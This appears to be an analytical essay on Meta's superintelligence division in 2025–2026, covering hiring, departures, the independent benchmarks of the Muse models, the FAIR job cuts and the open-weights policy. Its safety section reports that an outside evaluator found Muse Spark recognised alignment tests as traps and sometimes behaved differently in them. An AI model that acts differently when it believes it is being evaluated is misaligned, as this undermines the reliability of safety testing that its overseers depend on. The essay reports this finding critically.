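The hiring freeze began shortly before the memo. The Wall Street Journal reported on August 20 that it had taken effect the previous week. By then Meta had hired more than 50 AI researchers and engineers, including over 20 from OpenAI and at least 13 from Google.

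The freeze stopped every team in MSL from hiring externally and employees from moving between teams within the division. Managers could still ask to fill "business critical roles". Wang's staff would consider these requests at weekly meetings, and outside hires needed his permission. Meta did not tell employees how long the freeze would last.

In the memo to managers that Field saw, Meta explained that it was starting to plan its 2026 budget after a year of great change and growth, and that such pauses had been common across the company for two years. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, publicly called the freeze "a temporary pause on some hiring", though the halt covered all MSL teams.

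Press reports on the freeze also described growing alarm about the cost of AI. The Journal cited a note in which Morgan Stanley warned that fast-rising stock pay could threaten Meta's ability to return money to shareholders. Dawn's *Meta freezes AI hiring, calls it ‘basic organisational planning’* (2025), based on Reuters, mentioned wider concern that AI investment was moving too fast. But the freeze was already in force before the Morgan Stanley note, dated August 18, and the fall in technology shares that week, so neither can have caused it.

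Concern about cost could still have played a part, since planning next year's headcount is partly a budget decision. Murphy and colleagues reported that same month that Meta was considering cuts to the AI division, which it made in October. The freeze therefore looks like a pause to decide which staff to keep. Meta was not retreating from AI spending, which kept rising.

### Who left, and from where

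Reports of resignations in August often treated every departure from MSL as a loss from its elite laboratory. The cases were quite different.

| Person | Connection to MSL | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ethan Knight | Member of TBD Lab | Returned to OpenAI after less than a month |
| Avi Verma | Recruited from OpenAI | Never started work; returned to OpenAI |
| Rishabh Agarwal | At Meta since April; never worked in TBD Lab | Left |
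| Rohan Varma | Wider MSL | Left |
| Chaya Nayak | Wider MSL; nine years at Meta | Joined OpenAI |
| Loredana Crisan | Generative AI group; ten years at Meta | Joined Figma |
| Bert Maher | Engineer; twelve years at Meta | Joined Anthropic |
| Tony Liu | Manager in computing infrastructure; eight years at Meta | Left |

A Meta spokesperson confirmed to Field that Knight was the only active member of TBD Lab to have left by August 29. The Decoder's *Meta's superintelligence hires left for OpenAI after only a few weeks* (2025) called Meta's distinction between the laboratory and the wider division "PR hair-splitting". The distinction still matters for judging whether Meta was losing its expensive recruits. One departure from a group of about 50 is a small loss. The wider division may have lost more, because the people who left it took years of knowledge of Meta's systems with them. Maher, for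 example, had helped build PyTorch and Triton, software that engineers use to write and run AI models, according to The National CIO Review's *Turnover Hits Meta’s New AI Division as Early Hires Exit*.

Meta nearly lost Zhao, whose departure would have been far more serious. Within days of arriving, he threatened to return to OpenAI and even signed the employment paperwork, four people told Murphy and colleagues. Meta named him chief scientist shortly afterwards. The company said he had been the scientific lead from the start and that it had only waited to formalize the title. TBD Lab later lost Ruoming Pang, a senior figure and former Apple executive, who left for OpenAI after seven months.

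### How good the Muse models were

TBD Lab released its first model, Muse Spark, which was also Meta's first reasoning model, on April 8, 2026, and kept the weights private. In Meta's own results, it was competitive with the leading models but behind them in several areas. Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* that after Llama 4 there was good reason to wait for outside tests.

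Artificial Analysis published the fullest independent series of tests in *Muse Spark* (2026) and its follow-ups, *Muse Spark 1.1*, *Muse Spark 1.2* and *Muse Spark 1.3*. Meta gave the firm early access, but the firm ran the tests itself.

| Model | Date of assessment | Index score | Best rival at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | April 8, 2026 | 52 | Three models ahead, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic |
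| Muse Spark 1.1 | July 10, 2026 | 51 | Claude Fable 5, 60 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | August 5, 2026 | 54 | Claude Opus 5, 61 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | September 2, 2026 | 61 | Claude Fable 5.1, 66 |

Scores from different rows can't be compared directly, because Artificial Analysis sometimes changes the tests in its index. By July it had rescored the first Muse Spark at 43, so version 1.1 was an eight-point improvement, although the table shows a one-point drop. The gap to the best rival at each date is a better guide, and it fell from nine points in July to seven in August and five in September. A stronger setting of version 1.3, then available only to Meta's partners, scored 62 and cut the gap to four.

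Llama 4 Maverick scored 18 on the index where Muse Spark scored 52. The gap overstates what the new team achieved, because Maverick was not a reasoning model.

The first Muse Spark interpreted images well but was weak at agentic work, in which a model carries out a long task using software tools. Artificial Analysis tests this by having models produce presentations, analyses and similar office work, and rates the results on a scale like the one used in chess. Muse Spark's rating rose from 1144 in the first version to 1709 in version 1.3. Version 1.3 cost $0.55 per task, compared with $0.95 for an OpenAI model with the same overall score.

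Some gains were smaller than they seemed. On a test that rewards correct facts and penalizes invented ones, Meta's score rose from 4 to 22 between the first version and version 1.2, even though accuracy fell from 45% to 38%. The score rose because the later models declined more questions, which makes them more trustworthy but doesn't mean they can answer more questions correctly.

These results make the harsher judgments of early summer out of date. In June a former Meta AI employee told the Financial Times that the company had "set a pretty low bar" for Muse Spark, and staff who tried it for programming still preferred Anthropic's Claude. When Meta released version 1.1 on July 9, it compared the model with its rivals' older releases, but Weiss (2026), in *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*, found that it trailed their newest models on a coding leaderboard. Developers could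 now use the model through Meta's own programming interface and test what Meta was actually offering, which settled one problem left over from Llama 4.

On October 12 Meta released Muse Wonder and a stronger version, Muse Wonder Full, both meant for agents that work through long tasks and remember what the user wants. The company now said it had caught up with the frontier (Bell, *Meta says it's caught up to the frontier*, 2026). Its shares rose about 4% that afternoon (AsiaOne, *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models to challenge Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). No independent score for Muse Wonder seems to have been widely reported, so the claim rests mostly on Meta's word, although the September result makes it plausible.

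Such rankings don't last long. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on a new version of the index on October 28, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra entered in second place in November. On Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* page, the stronger setting, which scored 62 in September, now scores 37, below the median of 44 for comparable models. The score fell partly because the tests became harder, and the model ranks lower because newer competitors have arrived.

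Meta had also launched Muse, an agent that works across a person's apps and continues tasks in the background, in September 2026. Keverenge (2026), in *Meta wants Muse to keep up with ChatGPT and Gemini*, wrote that Android Authority's staff had found it "surprisingly useful in practice". Zuckerberg said more than 10 million people had used it, according to a Fortune headline. That is a fast start for a new product but a small number for a company whose apps reach billions, and it does not measure how many people kept using Muse.

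### Was Muse Spark built "from scratch"?

When Meta launched Muse Spark, it wrote that its team had spent nine months rebuilding its AI systems from the ground up, including the model design, training methods and data selection. It said the new methods needed less than a tenth of the computing power to match Llama 4 Maverick. Wang later suggested that the team had developed Muse Spark "from scratch".

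People familiar with the project gave the Financial Times a different account. They said an attempt to write entirely new training code had run into difficulties, and the team ended up using some of Meta's existing infrastructure, including code and datasets associated with Llama 4. The team had also used open models from other companies, some of them Chinese, in training. Wang's remark annoyed employees who felt he was ignoring the Llama team's work.

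Part of the disagreement may be over the meaning of "from scratch". Engineers say they train a model from scratch when its parameters start from random values, even if they reuse code and data. Wang's statement could be true in that sense. Meta's broader claim to have rebuilt everything from the ground up is harder to reconcile with the newspaper's account. The newspaper's sources are anonymous, but there were several, and Meta's statement to the paper praised Wang's record without disputing this point. If the sources are right, Muse Spark drew partly on the work of the organization that Wang had dissolved and whose members he had mostly kept out of TBD Lab.

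### Why the structure can't take all the credit

Meta's models clearly improved after August 2025, but the reorganization was only one of several changes. Meta had also hired dozens of researchers who had recently built reasoning models elsewhere, and they might have done well under Cox's May structure too.

Meta expects its capital spending, most of it on data centres and their equipment, to roughly double in 2026 from $72.2 billion in 2025. It has raised the lower end of its 2026 forecast at every quarterly report since January, from $115 billion to $135 billion in October, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*. These sums also pay for computers that select posts and advertisements, so they do not show how much TBD Lab received.

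The laboratory also had a year to learn from rivals' published methods and open models as the whole field advanced. The August structure changed in March 2026, when Meta set up an applied AI engineering organization under Maher Saba, who reports to chief technology officer Andrew Bosworth rather than to Wang. An internal memo quoted by Kahn called the new organization "the data engine that helps our models get better, faster". Many observers thought Zuckerberg was hedging his bet on Wang. Meta therefore produced the later Muse models, which came closest to the frontier, under a modified version of the August structure.

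The release schedule offers some support for the small-team idea. After a year without a major model, Meta released four versions of Muse Spark in five months and Muse Wonder about six weeks later. Russ Salakhutdinov, a former Meta vice-president of AI research, told the Financial Times that TBD Lab had done a "very impressive" amount in a short time. But a well-funded larger team with the same recruits might have done as much, and no comparison exists that could show whether team size made the difference.

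### Safety work inside the division

None of the four tasks Field quotes from the August memo was safety, although Friedman's product group absorbed the trust team. Wang later reshaped Meta's AI safety work around a new team known internally as TBA ("To Be Aligned"), a play on the name of his laboratory. Meta has disclosed little about the team's size or powers. In June 2026 MSL also hired Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo, the founders of the security startup Virtue AI, to help protect AI agents, according to Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026). Wang warned in November 2026 that "superintelligence is arriving" and that humanity could hardly expect to keep control of AI that improves itself without constraints.

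In July, Meta released image and video models and let people use AI to alter photos from other users' public Instagram accounts without asking the account owners. Weiss reported that many Instagram users were outraged.

Meta published safety results for Muse Spark in the technical post that accompanied its release. On one benchmark, the model refused 98% of requests that could help someone develop a biological weapon. Meta also disclosed that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had found that Muse Spark recognized tests at a higher rate than any other model Apollo had observed, and frequently identified the scenarios as "alignment traps". A model that can spot a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use, which makes good results harder to trust. Meta followed up and found early evidence that this awareness changed the model's behaviour on a small number of alignment tests, but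 judged that this was "not a blocking concern for release".

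## The October 2025 job cuts and Meta's open research

On October 22, 2025, two months after Wang divided MSL into four groups, Meta cut about 600 of the division's jobs across FAIR, the AI product teams and AI infrastructure. TBD Lab lost no jobs and kept hiring, as Axios' *Meta slashes jobs in its AI operations* reported from an internal memo. The lab had just recruited Ananya Kumar, a research scientist at OpenAI, and had earlier hired Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab.

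Wang gave speed as the reason in his memo. With a smaller team, he wrote, "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision", and each person would be "more load-bearing". Saving money was probably a lesser motive, since Meta had announced a $27 billion deal for a data centre in Louisiana the day before (Capoot, *Meta cuts 600 jobs from artificial intelligence unit, tells staff not to work*).

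Meta told at least some of those affected that they would leave on November 21. Until then they were on a "non-working notice period", without access to internal systems but free to look for another job at Meta. The company offered 16 weeks of severance pay plus two weeks for each completed year of service, minus the notice period. Someone with four years at Meta would have received about 20 weeks' pay on top of a month's notice.

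The notices Meta filed with state authorities give a later date, around December 22, so the terms may have differed between groups of staff. *Meta, Applied Materials reveal plans for Bay Area layoffs* (Avalos, 2025) quotes the California notice, under which anyone who accepted another Meta job before the separation date would stay employed. Wang expected most affected staff to find one. The figure of 600 therefore counts jobs Meta removed from MSL, and far fewer people may have left the company.

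### How much of the cut fell on FAIR

Press reports put MSL's size at just under 3,000. Buntz (2025), in *Meta cuts 600 AI roles months after reports of $100M+ offers*, is explicit that this was the number after the cuts. MSL would then have had about 3,600 people before them, and

600 / 3,600 ≈ 17%,

or one job in six. GeekWire repeats the figure without making clear whether it includes the 600. If it does, the share rises to 20%.

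Meta named the three areas it was cutting but did not say how many jobs each would lose. Many readers thought all 600 were in FAIR. Neowin's *Meta cuts 600 AI jobs from FAIR and other AI divisions* opened with that claim, although its headline and a later sentence mention the other units. EMARKETER's *Meta slashes AI research team to fast-track product rollouts* said the layoffs were concentrated in FAIR and credited Axios, whose report contains no such statement.

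The state notices only partly show which jobs were cut from FAIR. Meta reported 308 planned job losses in Menlo Park, California, and 101 in Washington state, a total of 409, or about two-thirds of the 600. (Buntz gives 318 for Menlo Park, but the separate entries listed by layofftracker.us add up to 308.) The Washington notice lists jobs by type, not by laboratory. According to GeekWire, they include AI researchers, software engineers, data scientists, product managers, privacy specialists and compliance analysts. The last three are unlikely to have been FAIR jobs. The AI researchers could have worked in any of the three areas, and the American notices do not cover FAIR's staff in Paris.

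FAIR lost senior people, including Yuandong Tian, a research director. The cuts also hit people who had only recently joined Meta. Jiaxun Cui, a researcher whom Tian had recommended to the company, complained that many newly hired PhDs had found their accounts deactivated, and compared Meta to *Squid Game*, the television drama in which the losers of children's games are killed. Tian apologized publicly. According to Longport's *Meta layoffs follow-up*, he said Cui had come to work on reinforcement learning but had done none, and had instead gone through "endless departmental restructuring" before losing the job within months. Two people's posts can't show what was typical, but they suggest a problem that Wang's memo left out, that researchers who change teams every few weeks get little research done.

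### Does Meta do less fundamental research?

Much of the press interpreted the cuts as a retreat from open fundamental research, meaning both that Meta does less of this research and that it shares less of its work. These claims need separate evidence, because a company can do fundamental research and keep it private, or release models without doing any.

When Meta formally cut FAIR's staff in October 2025, the lab had already lost control of Llama two years before, and critics had been describing its decline since the spring. Tighter publishing rules and LeCun's wish to leave also predated the cuts, though people often attribute both to them.

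Shortly before the cuts, The Information reported that FAIR's researchers now had to put their work through an additional review before publication. Two people described the new rule, and six said some members of the laboratory thought it restricted a freedom they had previously had. Meta had spent much of the year pressing FAIR to contribute more to products and spend less time sharing research that could help competitors. A spokesperson, quoted in heise online's *FAIR*, replied that research was a main pillar of MSL and that "we have not prevented researchers from publishing".

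Both statements can be true, because a review can delay a paper, remove details from it or discourage someone from writing it without the company stopping anyone from publishing. How much the rule matters depends on how many papers it has held back and for how long. Neither side gave numbers.

In September, LeCun was angry enough to tell colleagues that perhaps he should resign as FAIR's chief scientist. The Information links his anger to the changes at the laboratory, while The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules* also attributes it partly to Zhao's appointment as chief scientist of the whole division. News that LeCun planned to leave came on November 11. Smith (2025) noted in *The rise of Yann LeCun, the 65-year-old NYU professor* that LeCun had reported to Cox until the summer and then to Wang.

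His own explanation, in the Financial Times interview that The Decoder summarized, concerned the direction of Meta's research more than its amount. He considers large language models a "dead end" on the way to superintelligence, and he described the new recruits as "completely LLM-pilled". He suspected that some people at Meta wanted him to keep this opinion to himself, and said that staying had become "politically difficult". He also complained that FAIR had produced "really cool stuff" that the product teams passed over for safe, proven methods.

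This last complaint weakens the case for using LeCun's departure as evidence against Wang's reorganization. The August plan was supposed to fix this problem by making FAIR a source of ideas for Meta's largest models. LeCun objected to who would choose those ideas. Because he thought language models were a dead end, he had little to gain from a laboratory whose job was to improve them, however well Meta funded it.

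LeCun now works on the alternative at Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI Labs), a company he co-founded in Paris in December 2025, with Alex LeBrun as chief executive and himself as executive chairman. The company is trying to build world models, systems that learn from video and spatial data how the physical world behaves so that they can plan and predict the results of actions. It raised $1.03 billion in March 2026. Its approach builds on V-JEPA, a design LeCun created at Meta. Because FAIR had published that work, he could continue it after leaving. For defenders of open research this is a success, but it is also a good example of the risk that made Meta more cautious about publishing.

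### FAIR after the cuts

FAIR still exists. *FAIR, Meta*, a profile that accompanies the AI Engineer conferences, described it in August 2026 as a working laboratory under Rob Fergus that shares papers, code, models and demonstrations. Its examples include SAM Audio and V-JEPA 2. SAM Audio isolates a chosen sound in a recording when the user describes it in words, points to its source in a video or marks when it occurs. V-JEPA 2 learns from video to predict what will happen next. After training on a small amount of robot data, an extended version planned how a robot arm should pick up and place objects, though it had not been trained on those tasks.

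These projects are substantial but weak evidence about FAIR's condition after October. V-JEPA 2 came out in June 2025, before the cuts. SAM Audio followed in December, but its researchers must have done most of the work before the cuts. Research takes long enough that a laboratory can keep releasing good results for a year after losing the people who would have started the next projects. The profile also draws mainly on Meta's own publications.

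Other signs of activity come from the use of FAIR's older research. In July 2026 Meta's *Reimagining Independence* described how the University of Pittsburgh uses two families of FAIR's vision models, SAM and DINO, in robots that assist people. Meta has also reported that Alta Daily, a styling app, used SAM to cut clothes out of their backgrounds in more than 20 million images. Both cases show that open research continues to be useful after its release, but they reveal little about how much new research FAIR is doing.

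Meta also continued to hire well-known scientists, though not necessarily for FAIR. Dawn Song, a computer security professor at Berkeley and one of the Virtue AI founders who joined Meta in June 2026, became a vice-president of AI research. She reports to Friedman, according to 机器之心's *计算机安全第一人宋晓冬，加入Meta*. The same article repeats a report that Denny Zhou, who founded the reasoning team for Google's Gemini, had gone to TBD Lab. Some of their work may well be fundamental research, but it would take place in groups whose main task is to build Meta's models and products, so it would not appear in FAIR's record.

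Meta's company-wide layoffs in 2026 make it hard to tell how much of any change in FAIR's size since 2025 is due to Wang's cuts. On May 20 Meta began laying off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its staff, and moved another 7,000 into four new organizations for AI work. SiliconANGLE's *Meta shifts 7,000 employees into four new AI units* (2026) lists them as Applied AI Engineering, Agent Transformation Accelerator XFN, Central Analytics and Enterprise Solutions. None is a research laboratory, and the article does not mention FAIR. Smaller layoffs in January and March had mainly affected Reality Labs, along with Facebook, recruiting, sales and operations.

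FAIR is probably doing less long-term research than it did in early 2025, because it lost researchers and its founder while Meta pushed those who remained towards products. We don't know how much less. A yearly count of its researchers and their papers would be better evidence than the departures and releases described above, and its share of Meta's computers would be better still. Buntz wrote that Meta was scaling FAIR back "significantly", which may be right, but the 600 jobs he cites were spread over three areas.

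### The argument over the cuts

CNBC, cited by Buntz, reported that insiders had called the AI unit "bloated" and said that FAIR and the product teams were competing for computing resources. Wang's argument about conversations has some mathematical support. A group of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so going from 3,600 to 3,000 people removes a sixth of the staff but about 31% of the pairs.

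That reasoning applies best to a group that has to agree on one thing, such as the design of a single large model. It is less convincing for a research laboratory, where a dozen small projects can run side by side and rarely need to make decisions together. Cutting one project does not speed up the others unless it frees computers or managers' time.

TBD Lab, which built Meta's improved 2026 models, was the one group that Wang had spared. The improvement is therefore very weak evidence that Meta was right to shrink the other groups, though it does offer some evidence about how small, well-equipped teams perform. At most, the cuts may have helped TBD Lab indirectly by freeing computing power.

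Another defence is that a company's research should serve its products, because shareholders pay for the research and competitors can read the papers for free. Some former Meta staff had made a similar argument in the spring.

Critics reply that nobody can predict which long-term research will prove useful, so a company that judges research by its present use will cut some of its most valuable projects. LeCun, for example, joined AT&T's Bell Labs in 1988, when most people thought neural networks impractical, and developed convolutional networks, which learn to recognize patterns in images. According to Smith, banks did not adopt a cheque-reading system based on them until the mid-1990s, and at one point it handled 10% to 20% of all cheques in the United States. Their larger use, in modern computer vision, came much later. Another example is Meta's own Llama, which came out of FAIR when the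 company had no other answer to ChatGPT.

The Bell Labs story supports the critics' view that such research is valuable, but it also supports Meta's view of who benefits, because AT&T paid for the early work and most of the eventual gains went to other companies, including Meta. A business could agree with the critics about lost discoveries and still prefer to let someone else pay for them. The stronger commercial reason to keep FAIR is that a company with good researchers can quickly recognize and use important ideas from elsewhere. FAIR did this with Llama, its version of a kind of model that others had built first.

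### What Meta opened and what it kept

Meta's policy on releasing model weights changed before the October cuts and for different reasons. In July 2024, Zuckerberg published a letter arguing that open-source AI was the way forward. In another letter on July 30, 2025, he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He did not promise to stop releasing models, and he set no rule for deciding which ones to withhold.

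When Meta launched Muse Spark, the new laboratory's first model, in April 2026, it kept the weights private. According to *Life After Llama*, it also withheld the number of parameters, the architecture, the training data and most details of the training method. Meta had disclosed the parameter counts and the number of experts even for Llama 4, which developers had criticized for poor documentation. The article called the change a significant loss for developers, many of whom had built projects on Llama.

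Meta then began to release some weights again, with Muse Glimmer, a small 30-billion-parameter model, in August and Muse Spark Open on October 15. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, about twice as many as Maverick, and uses 42 billion of them for each token. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as version 1.2 of Muse Spark, which Meta's customers had been using since August.

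| Model | First release | Weights as of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | April 5, 2025 | Open from the first day |
| Muse Spark | April 8, 2026 | Closed |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | August 5, 2026 | Open since October 15, as Muse Spark Open |
| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | Open |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | September 2, 2026 | Closed |
| Muse Wonder | October 12, 2026 | Closed |

In April 2025 Meta openly released its best finished models on the day it announced them. By October 2026 it was opening a model ten weeks after first releasing it, when two newer models had already replaced it. According to AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open* (2026), Meta said that Muse Spark Open was less capable than Muse Wonder. Kitson (2026) reported in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that the company wants to keep Wonder proprietary.

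Meta is less open than it was with Llama, though much more open than it looked in April 2026. In *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, Chen (2026) called the October release a reversal, which is accurate if compared with the first Muse Spark. Meta's announcement, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), claimed the lead only among American models. That leaves out Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, whose open models had already passed Llama 4 in 2025.

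Muse Spark Open's size limits who can run it. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, the weights alone need about 1.6 terabytes of memory. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, they still need roughly 400 gigabytes. Apple's figure of more than 36 tokens per second, which AiSeek cites, is for four linked Macs, though Meta advertises that the model runs on a desktop. Most developers will rent it from a cloud service instead. Muse Glimmer is more practical for someone with a single good computer, since it would need about 60 gigabytes uncompressed or 15 compressed.

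Developers also learn less from weights than from a research paper. With the code that PyTorch describes, they can run Muse Spark Open and train it further on their own examples or by reinforcement learning, but they cannot learn from the weights what data Meta used or which of its experiments failed. The same was true of Llama. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, never accepted Meta's description of Llama as open source, partly because Meta did not give information about the training data.

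Safety could explain why Meta waited. A company can correct or withdraw a model it runs on its own computers, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded, and users can train the safeguards out of them. Meta said it had given Muse Spark Open extra safety training and checked it against internal risk thresholds before the release, which fits the caution in Zuckerberg's letter. But commercial interest would have led to much the same schedule, since Meta released the weights three days after launching Muse Wonder, when it had the least to lose commercially by giving away the older model.
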